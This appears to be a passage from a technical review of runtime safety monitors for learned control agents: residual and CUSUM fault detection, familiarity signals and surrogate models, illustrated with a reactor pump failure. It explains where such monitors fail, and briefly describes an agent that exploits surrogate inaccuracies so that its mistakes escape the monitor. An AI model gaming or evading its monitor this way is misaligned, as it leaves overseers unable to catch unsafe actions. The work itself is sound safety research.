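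*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) shows, on a simulated four-legged robot, that a detector can recognise unusual states but miss changed behaviour. One detector, which uses the uncertainty in an agent's own estimates of future reward, picked out rarely visited states with an AUROC of 0.88. When the researchers changed the strength of the robot's motors to between 50% and 150% of normal, it scored 0.38, worse than guessing. Their own detector, which checks each change of state against a learned model, scored 0.86.

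Some plant changes show up in the readings. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, simulated a particle accelerator in which an agent sets the strength of 22 focusing magnets. The agent had trained with every magnet in a fixed place. When they moved one magnet a metre along the beamline, the beam's profile became jagged. An autoencoder compressed each profile from 16,000 numbers to three, and the Mahalanobis distance from the training profiles rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6.

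That separation is modest. Saxena and Scheinker's proposed rule for switching to a backup controller uses squared distances and assumes that normal profiles follow a bell-shaped distribution. If the distances reported here are also squared and that assumption holds, about 17% of normal profiles would exceed 5. Saxena and Scheinker give no detection rates and have not yet tested the complete switching controller. A worn pump running at normal speed produces an even weaker signal.

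### Comparing a forecast with the measurement

The remedy is to have the surrogate forecast the next readings and then compare the forecast with what happens.

1. The surrogate takes in the current readings and the commanded action, and predicts the next readings.
2. The plant responds, and the sensors measure the result.
3. The monitor subtracts the prediction from the measurement, which gives the residual.
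4. It divides the residual by the size of error to expect from a healthy plant.

The result is the standardised residual:

*z = (measured − predicted) / √(model spread² + sensor noise²)*

In an invented example, the surrogate predicts that the sodium above the core will cool by 3 °C over the next step, but it cools by only 1 °C, leaving a residual of 2 °C. If the ensemble's members disagree by 0.3 °C and the sensor noise is 0.2 °C, the expected spread is √(0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.36 °C. Dividing the residual by this spread gives a *z* of about 5.5. If the errors are normally distributed, a healthy plant would produce a value that large less than once in ten million steps.

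Dividing by the spread prevents false plant-fault alarms when the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Had the ensemble members disagreed by 2 °C, the same residual would have given an unremarkable *z* of about 1, and the familiarity signal would have raised the flag instead. A large *z* with low uncertainty suggests that the plant has changed.

If the surrogate received the measured coolant flow instead of the commanded pump speed, it would correctly predict the smaller temperature drop. The residual would then be close to zero even though the pump was failing.

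### Adding up small errors

A residual of 5.5 stands out on its own. A slightly worn pump might leave the sodium only 0.54 °C warmer than predicted, a *z* of 1.5. With random noise on top, a threshold of 4 would catch that about once in 160 steps. The error recurs at every step, however, so a monitor can add it up. The usual method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954:

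*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + |zₜ| − k)*

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises a flag when the sum passes a threshold *h*. Each step subtracts a small slack *k* from the sum, and the maximum keeps the sum from going below zero, so a long healthy period can't offset a later fault.

The slack *k* has to exceed the average of |*z*| on a healthy plant, which is about 0.8 for bell-shaped noise. With *k* = 0.5, the sum would grow by about 0.3 per step even with nothing wrong, and pass a threshold of 8 after about 27 steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for such detectors, avoids this by subtracting the normal average as well as the slack. Setting *k* to 1.3 has the same effect.

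The monitor can also keep the sign of *z*, so that random errors in opposite directions cancel, and run a second sum for errors in the other direction. The delay before an alarm is roughly *h* divided by the sum's average growth per step. The table gives this approximate delay in steps for *h* = 8.

| Persistent error, in expected spreads | Absolute values, *k* = 1.3 | Signed values, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
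| 1 | no reliable alarm | 16 |
| 1.5 | 31 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |

Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but lengthens every delay in proportion. In the reactor, if each step lasted one second and the command went out ten seconds into the accident, an alarm after 31 steps would come at 41 seconds. Without any action, the fuel temperature peaks at about 53 seconds.

The sum also accumulates the surrogate's prediction errors. If its predictions in some familiar region are always 0.6 spreads too low, the signed sum grows by 0.1 per step and triggers a false alarm after about 80 steps. Engineers should therefore set *k* and *h* from long healthy runs rather than from the surrogate's uncertainty estimates alone.

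Averaging over a fixed window works on the same principle, because the random error in the mean of *T* residuals shrinks as 1/√*T*. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tried this on emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. One network predicted the car's next state from its state and action, and a second predicted how large the error should normally be. A statistical test checked whether the average error differed from zero. When they made the car accelerate 10% harder, which was enough to cause some collisions, the test detected the change with an AUROC of 0.82. It needed more than 50 samples, or five seconds of driving, during which a car at 50 km/h covers almost 70 metres.

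### Detection rates on simulated agents

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early benchmark that researchers still use. They trained an agent for each of seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking. At a random moment in each test run, they introduced one of eight faults. Four affected the sensors (noise, a dead sensor, miscalibration and slow drift), and four affected the plant (wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered parts such as a weaker engine). The faults were mild enough that the agent would not crash immediately. Ensembles trained on normal runs predicted the next observation, and a CUSUM tracked the prediction errors.

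Averaged over four types of predictor, the AUROC ranged across tasks from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, but only from 0.77 to 0.83 for plant faults. Yet the plant faults did more damage. The lander's average score fell from 213.5 to between 81 and 118 under plant faults, and to between 124 and 186 under sensor faults.

Alarms came five to seven steps after the fault on average. They also sounded in 9% to 18% of normal time steps, which means at least five false alarms a minute at one reading a second. Danesh and Fern say practical use would need a false-alarm rate orders of magnitude lower. Their networks received past observations but not the agent's actions, so the networks could not distinguish a change in the plant from a change in the agent's behaviour.

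These AUROCs may also be somewhat too high. Danesh and Fern compared the scores before and after the fault within each run, but prediction errors can rise late in a run even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues scored fault-free flights of the lander as if a fault had begun a third of the way through, and several detectors still had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty flight with a healthy one at the same time step.

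That stricter test compared eight detectors on nine faults, and the best was a residual. It is the smallest difference between the measured next state and an ensemble's predictions of it from the state and the action. Its average AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.720 for ensemble disagreement and 0.649 for the Mahalanobis distance.

The residual scored higher on larger faults. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged every change in the lander's state by 15%, it scored 0.61. At 60% it scored 0.83, and at 120% it scored 0.93. When they applied the 120% enlargement only while the main engine was firing, it scored 0.64. That fault resembles the worn pump, which malfunctions only under one command. The score is low partly because the test treats every step after the onset as faulty, including those with the engine off.

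The residual had a good AUROC but raised its alarm late. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it reached on healthy validation data. Across the nine faults, the alarm came on average 272 steps into the 334 that remained in the flight when the fault began. A detector that uses rolling statistics such as averages and slopes caught the constant enlargement after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.90. The CUSUM detector's average AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. Its sum also tended to grow during fault-free flights, which suggests that its reference value suited the early part of a flight better than the later part.

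### What a guaranteed detection rate covers

Prashant and colleagues detect abnormal steps with five autoencoders, each trained to reconstruct the state after a step from the state before it. They choose a fraction *δ* and set the threshold so that this fraction of the reconstruction errors from normal operation falls below it. The detector flags a step if all five networks' errors exceed the threshold. They claim this is guaranteed to catch at least 1 − *δ* of the abnormal steps.

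With *δ* = 0.05, the threshold lies at the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so about 95% of normal errors also exceed it. The calibration data contain no abnormal steps, so they can establish nothing more than this. The detection rate also depends on the assumption that a changed plant produces errors at least as large as those of a healthy one. This assumption is often reasonable, but a weakened motor can violate it, as the robot experiments below show.

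Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the claim further. If each network's error exceeded the threshold 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would exceed it together only 77% of the time. The rule is meant to reduce false alarms, and Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also means a high false-alarm rate. Calibration data from a healthy plant can support a guarantee about false alarms, but only if the threshold is near the top of the range of normal errors.

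The measured results don't depend on the guarantee. Over 2,000 episodes in each of four tasks, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 overall and from 0.73 to 0.81 for changed environments alone.

### Surprise in a world model

Some agents learn or plan with a world model, a surrogate that compresses observations into a small internal state and predicts how that state changes after each action. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) turned one such model, DreamerV2, into a detector. At each step the model estimates the state twice, first from the history alone and then from the history and the new image. The detector measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two estimates, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

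In place of a tuned threshold, they compare the surprise with two other divergences from the full estimate. The detector flags a step when

*surprise > D(neither history nor image) − D(image only)*

where each *D* is the divergence between the full estimate and the one that the model makes from the inputs in brackets. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps on its own. In normal operation the history predicts the state well, so the surprise is small, and the image alone is also informative, so the right-hand side is large. An unexpected change raises the surprise and often shrinks the right-hand side.

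In unchanged environments, this rule raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, compared with about 30% for Danesh and Fern's method. It detected some plant changes much better than others. For a walking robot with lower or higher friction, the AUROC was 0.96 or more, and alarms came within about 17 steps on average. For a four-legged robot with altered damping, the AUROC was 0.51 and the delay was 90 to 113 steps. Danesh and Fern's method did no better on that fault. Because the rule has no threshold, an operator who worries more about missed changes than false alarms has no setting to adjust.

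Surprise can also come from gaps in the training data. In a small grid world, an agent had always crossed a doorway from left to right and had hardly ever seen the back of the door. The detector flagged ordinary views of the door, although the real change was that a goal no longer worked. Training from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. A separate familiarity signal could help distinguish such cases, since the back of the door was a state shift and the disabled goal was a dynamics shift.

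*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies the signed CUSUM, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 8, to the same kind of surprise in the newer DreamerV3. This agent keeps learning, so its surprise drifts even when the plant is unchanged. Yang therefore standardises each value against the previous 100. In three runs with a simulated walker, there were no false alarms before gravity doubled, and the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames afterwards, which is two to ten readings at one reading every 100 frames.

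A moving baseline absorbs slow changes, so a pump that wears out over weeks might never trigger the alarm. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work and reports the automatic alarm for the gravity change but not for the study's other fault, a halving of motor strength. A surrogate that has stopped learning can keep a fixed baseline, which does not absorb slow changes.

### Looking for the mark of a particular fault

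A fault can also make the residual smaller. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied robots that plan with a frozen world model, one that no longer learns. When a motor weakens, the robot moves less, and the model predicts small movements more accurately, so the total error can fall. For the weakest faults they tried, detecting the fault from the size of the residual gave an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60.

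Their method, ACTUS, uses the direction of the residual as well. The engineer first lists the ways in which a command might go wrong, such as arriving rotated or scaled. For each one, the method calculates how the predicted next state would change if the command were slightly altered in that way. These changes form the columns of a matrix *J*, and the score is

*s = Jᵀ Σ⁻¹ r*

where *r* is the residual and *Σ* is the covariance of the model's normal errors. Suppose a worn pump would warm two thermometers equally, and their normal errors are independent and of equal size. Residuals of +0.5 and +0.5 °C then add up to a high score, while +0.5 and −0.5 °C cancel to zero, although both pairs are equally large.

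Li and colleagues also derived how detectable a fault should be. The strength of the evidence grows with the number of steps and with the square of the fault's size, so a fault half as large takes four times as many steps to detect. Over 254 simulated faults, the measured AUROC stayed within 0.05 of the theoretical value. The theory also accounts for the part of the model's error that stays constant throughout a session and looks just like a fault. Because of this error, a fault smaller than the usual variation between sessions can't be detected however long the session runs, unless some healthy operation is recorded in the same session.

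ACTUS was tested on a real robot arm with a 10° offset in its base joint, which the joint's own sensor did not register. The model estimated the offset at 10.1° from the wrist camera. Correcting the commands by that amount cut the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the arm's normal repeatability. ACTUS goes beyond an advisory monitor because it alters commands, and it isn't an independent check because it relies on the same world model as the planner. An advisory version could raise the alarm and name the likely fault without changing the commands.

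A detected fault may be harmless. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) assumes that an agent is uncertain wherever its world model makes large errors, because both learned from the same data. But in one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, the uncorrected planner succeeded almost as often with faulty actuators (75.2%) as without (76.0%).

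### Sensor fault or plant fault?

A thermocouple that suddenly reads 2 °C too high can produce the same residual as the worn pump. Danesh and Fern's error score responds to both kinds of fault but does not distinguish between them. Neither did Gardille and Ahmad's test, which detected heavy rain at sunset (AUROC 0.93) as well as the change in acceleration. The rain did not affect the car's mechanics, but it caused the vision network to overestimate the distance to the obstacle.

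Timing can sometimes distinguish a sensor fault from a change in the plant. If the surrogate predicts how much the next reading will differ from the latest one, a sudden constant sensor offset causes one large residual and then mostly disappears from the residuals, because the next prediction starts from the shifted reading. A worn pump causes a residual at every step in which the agent relies on it, but a steadily drifting sensor also causes one at every step. Checking against a second sensor of a different kind is more dependable than timing. On the robot arm, for example, the camera detected an offset that the joint sensor missed.

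The distinction matters most when a system responds to surprise by discarding data. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues let simulated cars and robots ignore faulty sensors. When surprise is high, the agent searches for the set of sensors that gives the least surprise and uses only those. An agent with only one camera rejects any image whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above average, and acts on the world model's prediction instead. In four-lane driving with glare, jitter, colour distortion or random noise, the single-camera version scored higher than the alternatives they tested.

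The multi-sensor tests covered up to five failed sensors, always with at least one still working, and the vehicle never changed. If its brakes had weakened, the surprising readings would have been correct, and an agent that discarded them would have kept acting on a forecast that assumed good brakes. A plant monitor should therefore report any sensor that gives surprising readings and keep those readings visible until someone has ruled out a change in the plant.

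### Late evidence and quiet plants

The monitor can't compute a residual until the plant has responded, so it can't check an action before the agent takes it. This may be acceptable for an agent that adjusts a pump every second, because a flag on one step comes in time for the next. But the residual is no use for vetting a single irreversible action, such as opening a relief valve. Danesh and Fern found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead improved the detection of sensor drift, a slow fault, but the monitor then has to wait that many steps before it can compare a prediction with the actual reading.

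An agent that makes only small changes to the plant also provides little evidence of how the plant responds. Suppose wear has reduced the extra cooling from pump 2 by a fifth. When the agent raises the pump speed by 50 percentage points, the surrogate predicts that the sodium will cool by 3 °C, but it cools by 2.4 °C. With the earlier spread of 0.36 °C, *z* is about 1.7. For a rise of 5 points, the predicted cooling is 0.3 °C and the measured cooling is 0.24 °C, so *z* is about 0.17. This is below the slack of 0.5, so a CUSUM would never reliably accumulate the deviation. By Li and colleagues' square law, even an ideal detector would need 100 times as many of the small steps to gather the same evidence.

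If the pump speed never changes, the monitor gets no evidence of this kind, however long it runs. A month of steady operation provides almost no information about how pump 2 will behave at 150% speed. Operators who want to know before an accident have to test the pump at a higher speed, because an advisory monitor cannot change the speed itself.

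## When does the surrogate's uncertainty say anything about the agent's recommendation?

Only the familiarity signal can warn of an irreversible action before it is taken. But the signal is based on the surrogate's training data, and the agent may have different inputs, different training data and a different task. Whether the signal justifies a warning about the agent therefore depends on how the two models are related.

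### Four combinations

The situation may or may not be familiar to the surrogate, and the recommendation may or may not be sound. The table gives an invented example of each combination, based on the EBR-II accident in which pump 1 slows down.

| | Sound recommendation | Unsound recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar, no flag** | Pump 1 slows as in the training runs, and the agent orders 150% speed from pump 2. | Pump 1 slows in the same way, but the agent's training penalised high pump speeds, and it orders only 110%. |
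| **Unfamiliar, flag** | The accident happens at 70% power, which no training run covers. The agent orders 150%, which is ample because the core produces less heat. | Both pumps slow together, which no training run covers. The agent orders 150% from the failing pump 2 when it should cut the reactor's power. |

The uncertainty check misses the order for 110% speed, but the surrogate is still useful there. NAMAC's training runs varied the response of pump 2, so a surrogate trained on them should predict the effect of 110% speed accurately. If it predicts a peak of 690 °C, a check against the 685 °C limit will reject the action. Low uncertainty shows only that the surrogate's forecast is fit to use, so the action still has to be judged by what the surrogate predicts.

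In both unfamiliar cases the forecast is unreliable, so the operator has lost one way of checking the action. If the uncertainty estimate works, a flag always means at least this. Concluding that the agent has probably made a mistake requires further justification.

### Conditions for the stronger reading

A flag counts against a recommendation only if flags are more common on unsound recommendations than on sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

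*odds of unsound after a flag = odds before × (share of unsound ones flagged ÷ share of sound ones flagged)*

Suppose 5% of recommendations are unsound, which is odds of 1 to 19. If the monitor flags 80% of the unsound ones and 10% of the sound ones, the ratio of these rates is 8, so a flag raises the odds that a recommendation is unsound to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. If it flags 20% of each, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 5%.

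The ratio is likely to be higher if the two models share training data or a simulator. A learned agent tends to fail in conditions its training data did not cover, and the surrogate's uncertainty flags those conditions only if the surrogate's data did not cover them either. If the agent trained at 70% power and the surrogate did not, most flags at 70% power will be false alarms. If only the surrogate trained at that power, the monitor will miss the agent's errors there.

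The surrogate's inputs should also include every variable that affects the agent's output, even those with no physical importance. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested agents that plan with learned world models on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Changing the background colour cut the success rate of two of these agents from 50.8% to 6%. If a surrogate had received only the positions of the pusher and the block, its uncertainty would have been the same before and after the change. An agent that reads gauges through a camera could fail in the same way when the lighting changes.

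These two conditions make a link plausible, but engineers still have to test the signal against the agent's errors. Many studies test it only against the errors of the model that produces it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, found only a weak link when they monitored a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Their familiarity monitor compared four simple properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the network's training images. It flagged 20% of the images with errors and 19% of the others. A flagged image therefore had a 21% chance of an error, compared with 20.2% for all test images.

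So a shared dataset was not enough, probably because those four properties had little to do with what made a runway hard to find. A second monitor compared the network's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. It also flagged 20% of the errors, but only 8% of the correct outputs, which raised the share of flagged outputs that were errors to 38%.

Familiarity was far more useful when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With moderate defocus blur, the network failed on 42% of images. The familiarity monitor caught every failure, whereas the internal monitor caught fewer than a quarter. But it did so by flagging every blurred image, including the 58% that the network handled correctly, so it detected the blur without separating good outputs from bad ones. Still, in a stream with equal numbers of ordinary and blurred images, 39% of flagged outputs would be wrong,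 compared with 20% of unflagged ones.

### Shared gaps and shared mistakes

When the surrogate and the agent are trained on the same data, both have to extrapolate in situations the data don't cover, so the surrogate's uncertainty should rise where the agent is likely to fail. But if the data include a situation that the simulator gets wrong, both models learn the same mistake from plenty of examples, and the surrogate's uncertainty is unlikely to reveal it.

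Suppose the simulator assumes that pump 2 delivers its full flow at any speed up to 150%, but vapour bubbles in the real pump reduce the flow above 130%. The agent orders 150%. The surrogate predicts 664 °C, comfortably within the limit, with little uncertainty because hundreds of training runs agree. The monitor therefore raises no flag, and the first sign of trouble is the residual.

Training the surrogate on different data, such as plant records, could expose the mistake, but the surrogate's training data would then overlap less with the agent's, making a flag less relevant to the agent. Mixing the two sources doesn't solve the problem. Where simulator and plant disagree, the training data would contain different answers for the same input, and the surrogate could model the difference as noise, which raises aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty. It is better to train one surrogate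 on the simulator and another on plant records, then compare their predictions on inputs familiar to both. A large difference there points to a mistake in the simulator. This works only for conditions the plant has already been through, which may not include a serious accident.

### Language-model agents

The link is weaker when the agent is a large general-purpose language model. Its training text includes manuals, textbooks and accident reports from many plants, so it may cover situations that are new to the surrogate. Such an agent might handle the accident at 70% power well, in which case the flag would be a false alarm.

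A language model can also make mistakes that have little to do with the state of the plant. It might confuse two units, overlook an instruction in a long log, or act on an outdated note that pump 2 is out of service. In all these cases the sensor readings are ordinary and the surrogate does not receive the log or the note, so its uncertainty stays low.

Suppose that, for these reasons, the monitor flags only 30% of unsound recommendations and 15% of sound ones. The ratio of these two rates drops from 8 to 2, so a flagged recommendation is unsound about 10% of the time instead of 30%.

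This weakness comes from the training data, not the type of model. Lee and colleagues trained their small language model for reactor control only on simulated manoeuvres, so a surrogate trained on the same simulator would have much the same gaps. If the agent is a general-purpose model, a flag mostly means that the surrogate can't be used to check the agent's answer.

### Scoring the state, the action or the whole plan

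Engineers can compute the familiarity signal for the current state alone, the state together with the proposed action, or the sequence of states the surrogate predicts will follow.

An uncertainty score for the state alone, *u(s)*, is available before the agent recommends an action, but it is the same whatever the agent recommends. If the agent responds to a familiar pump failure by switching pump 2 off, which no training run includes, *u(s)* stays low. A score for the state and action together, *u(s, a)*, should rise. A monitor meant to judge recommendations needs at least *u(s, a)*.

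But *u(s, a)* covers only one step, and a familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar state. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone that flies straight because there is no obstacle in the next step, and then can't turn in time. The drone was in an "irrecoverable" state before it hit anything. Similarly, a plant's state can be well inside the training data even when no available action will keep it there.

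One remedy is to score every state in a proposed plan. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, did this for a simulated robot arm that pushed small particles, pushed a rope and moved a cloth. A world model predicted the states that each candidate plan would produce. An autoencoder trained on the same images as the world model then tried to reconstruct each predicted state, and the planner chose the plan with the lowest cost:

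*cost = distance of the final state from the goal + w × sum of the reconstruction errors*

At the best weight *w* for each task, the novelty term reduced the final distance from the goal by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. With the particles, the smallest weight made the result 8% worse than no novelty term at all, and with the rope the gain shrank from 27% to 7% as the weight rose from 0.125 to 0.5. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large novelty term outweighs the goal. Each result averages only five scenes, and they picked the best weight on those same scenes, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

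They also acknowledge that the method is biased against unfamiliar states, even good ones. In their system this bias changes what the robot does, whereas an advisory monitor would compute the same errors for the agent's plan and only report them.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), the paper behind Kang's article, builds the look ahead into the score itself. It combines a density model of states and actions with a Lyapunov function, a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system will stay stable. The score starts as −log *P(s, a)*, which is high for rare combinations. A repeated update then raises it wherever the future looks worse than the present:

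*G(s, a) = max { −log P(s, a), lowest G(s′, a′) over the next actions a′ }*

Here *s′* is the next state. Once the updates converge, *G* is the highest unfamiliarity the plant will reach if every later action is the best available. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the proposed action scores 2 on density alone, so a one-step check doesn't flag it. If the three actions possible in the next state have *G* values of 6, 7 and 9, the proposed action's *G* is max(2, 6) = 6, and the monitor flags it one step before the plant leaves the region the data covers.

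The agent may not choose the best available action later, so *G* can be too optimistic about a particular agent. For a monitor, it makes sense to replace the lowest value with the value of the action this agent would choose in *s′*. That requires running the agent on predicted states, which takes little compute for a small policy but a lot of time and compute for a large language model.

The two methods also combine the steps differently, one by summing their scores and the other by taking the maximum. A plan with scores of 1, 1, 9 and 1 has a lower sum than a plan that scores 3.5 at each of four steps (12 against 14), so it counts as more familiar under the sum. Under the maximum, it counts as far less familiar (9 against 3.5). The maximum is probably the better choice for a monitor, since one step far outside the data can make every later prediction worthless.

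Both methods can still be wrong because they depend on learned models. The autoencoder scores the states that the world model predicts, so if the world model wrongly predicts that the plant will return to normal, those states look familiar and the plan gets a good score. Kang notes that a learned Lyapunov density model can also suffer from distribution shift, which weakens its guarantee in proportion to the learning errors. It still did better than one-step density models on several simulated tasks. The threshold mattered there too, as a hopping robot fell over when the threshold was too loose and stood still when it was too strict.

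### An agent that outgrows the surrogate's data

The agent itself can cause the shift. Engineers often train a surrogate on random or routine actions, but a good agent may drive the plant into states that those actions almost never produce.

In *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, Plotzki and Peitz (2026) saw this in a simulated layer of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. The fluid circulates in four rolling cells. An agent controls 12 heaters along the bottom and tries to reduce the heat flow, measured by the Nusselt number. A value of 1 means conduction alone, and the uncontrolled fluid has a value of 4.00. The agents learned to merge the four cells into two, which carry less heat.

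One surrogate was trained on 3,300 simulations with random heating, each 400 steps long. Two-cell states were so rare in these 1.3 million steps that the surrogate couldn't predict them. Agents trained only inside this surrogate stopped improving at a Nusselt number of 3.31, compared with 2.74 for an agent trained on the full simulation.

Now imagine this surrogate as the monitor of the better agent. If its uncertainty estimate worked, the flags would begin when the cells merged, just as the agent was doing its job best. This is the unfamiliar but sound combination, and a more capable agent would cause more of it. (The surrogate in the study gives no uncertainty, so this remains a prediction.)

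The opposite problem arises if an agent trains inside the same surrogate that later monitors it. The agent learns to prefer actions with good predicted results, including those whose results the surrogate overestimates. Kang describes this as exploiting the model's inaccuracies. The agent's mistakes then cluster where the surrogate's predictions are wrong, and if the surrogate's uncertainty is also low there, the monitor will miss them.

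Plotzki and Peitz also trained a surrogate on data from an agent that was learning at the same time. The surrogate could predict two-cell states, and agents trained in it reached 2.97. But it was less accurate for the initial four-cell flow, where it predicted more chaotic motion than the full simulation produced. They suggest that the surrogate had fitted the agent's well-chosen actions too closely.

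A monitor's surrogate therefore needs data from both ordinary operation and the states this particular agent takes the plant into. Whenever engineers retrain the agent, they should run the new version in the full simulator and add the results to the surrogate's data. Otherwise, the monitor will start to flag the agent's improvements.

### Is novelty the wrong target?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should look for errors and that novelty is only a rough substitute. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

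*scope of f = { x : f(x) is correct }*

An ideal monitor flags everything outside this set and nothing inside it. Another model will usually fail on different inputs, so it needs a different monitor. In the Push-T tests, changing the shape of the pusher cut one world-model agent's success rate from 50.8% to 26% but left the other's almost unchanged at 52%. A single measure of the new shape's novelty could not have predicted both results.

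Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector to find out how much a better one would help. They tested image classifiers on a mix of familiar and novel images, and used the true labels to flag exactly the novel ones. In 18 of the tests, the novel images showed classes that the classifier had no label for, so every flag caught an error. Even in those tests, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images.

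The perfect detector did worse on altered versions of familiar images. It missed more of the errors and flagged many images that the classifier got right. At a brightness factor of 2, for example, one classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would have raised a false alarm four times out of five.

They also found a way to improve monitors slightly. Monitors usually treat all the training data as examples of safe input, including cases the model gets wrong. Leaving those cases out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with no loss of precision. In a plant, a distance-based monitor could do the same by comparing the present situation only with runs in which the agent succeeded. The surrogate should still train on the failures, since it has to predict them.

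Prediction error doesn't reliably predict failure either. Maes and colleagues ran 256 plans in each of four settings, ranging from the training data to random starting points with altered colours, shapes and sizes. The world model's prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong distribution shift. A second world model gave the same result.

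They conclude that the failures are caused by unfamiliar inputs rather than by the size of the prediction errors. The overlap supports only the claim that error size is not the cause, because they did not test a familiarity score against the outcome of each plan. One likely explanation for the overlap is that an average error counts all parts of the scene equally. In a reactor, an error of 5 °C in the cool inlet may be harmless, while the same error at the hottest point of the fuel could use up the safety margin. The world model here was also the planner's own, and there is even less reason to expect a separate surrogate to make large errors on exactly the plans that fail.

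Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, had already proposed keeping the idea of distribution shift but counting only harmful shifts. Under their definition, new conditions are out-of-distribution only if they raise the agent's expected cost. They first train an agent with a guaranteed upper bound on its average cost under training conditions. Then they run it *n* times in the new conditions. If the average cost exceeds the bound by *d*, the probability of seeing a cost at least that high when nothing harmful has changed is at most

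*p = exp(−2nd²)*

One of their robot arms had learned to grasp mugs. A failed grasp counted as 1, and the bound was 0.1. If half the grasps failed, *d* would be 0.4, and *p* would fall below 0.05 after ten attempts. When a real arm had to grasp bowls instead of mugs, *p* fell below 0.05 after three attempts.

Farid and colleagues gave a simulated drone a new arrangement of obstacles that was no harder than the old one. The cost-based method flagged 0.1% of the test sets, while two standard detectors, which use the outputs of the agent's network, flagged 100% and 98.6%. The cost-based method also detected a strong wind from a fan, which the drone's depth images couldn't show. A familiarity signal computed from those images would have missed the wind.

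The method can react only after the agent has performed badly, which is unacceptable if one bad result means damaged fuel. A graded cost helps. The drone's cost rose as the drone neared an obstacle, so a near miss counted before any crash. A reactor's cost could similarly rise as the margin below 685 °C shrinks. But graded evidence can accumulate slowly. After the real drone had made ten flights through denser obstacles, the result was still inconclusive. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of real ones, so that the robot need not risk failure first. A surrogate could supply those predictions.

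### Asking the agent, or predicting its results

An agent's own stated confidence can be nearly useless, though asking for it would be simpler than using a surrogate. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied two language-model agents that wrote code to operate simulated apps, did household tasks in a text world and shopped in a simulated online store. When asked for its confidence, one of them, Gemma-4-31B, gave the maximum of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so no confidence threshold can separate the good steps from the bad ones within that group.

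The probabilities that a language model assigns to its words are more informative. A classifier that combined 14 measures based on them separated failed app tasks from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for the other agent, Qwen3.6-35B. These scores are useful but modest, and the classifier used whole runs after they had ended. Individual measures can also mislead. The probability that the model assigns to its own answer being true scored 0.44 on Qwen's runs, slightly worse than chance. Li and colleagues did not test a surrogate, so their results don't show which of the two signals is better.

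Another option is to monitor the agent's internal features directly. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an output when the internal features that normally support it are missing, even if the input looks valid and the output is confident. This targets the agent's own errors more directly than a surrogate can. But it requires access to the agent's internal values, which the supplier of a commercial language model may not provide, and the runway experiments suggest that such monitors can fail under severe distribution shift.

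A surrogate can also predict the agent's results instead of the plant's next readings. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses surrogate models this way in a framework called factorized machine self-confidence. The framework rates an agent's competence on five factors: the expected outcome, the quality of its decision-making algorithm, the validity of its model and data, its alignment with the user's intent, and its past experience. The evaluator defines an acceptable outcome, and the framework estimates how likely the agent is to achieve it.

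For the reactor, engineers could run the agent through several thousand simulated accidents, let it make every decision, and record the final margin below 685 °C. They would then train an ensemble to predict that margin from the first readings. If the errors follow a bell curve, a predicted margin of 20 °C with a spread of 8 °C means about a 0.6% chance of exceeding the limit. If the spread is 25 °C instead, the chance is 21%. Low familiarity widens the spread and so raises the estimated risk, especially where the margin is thin.

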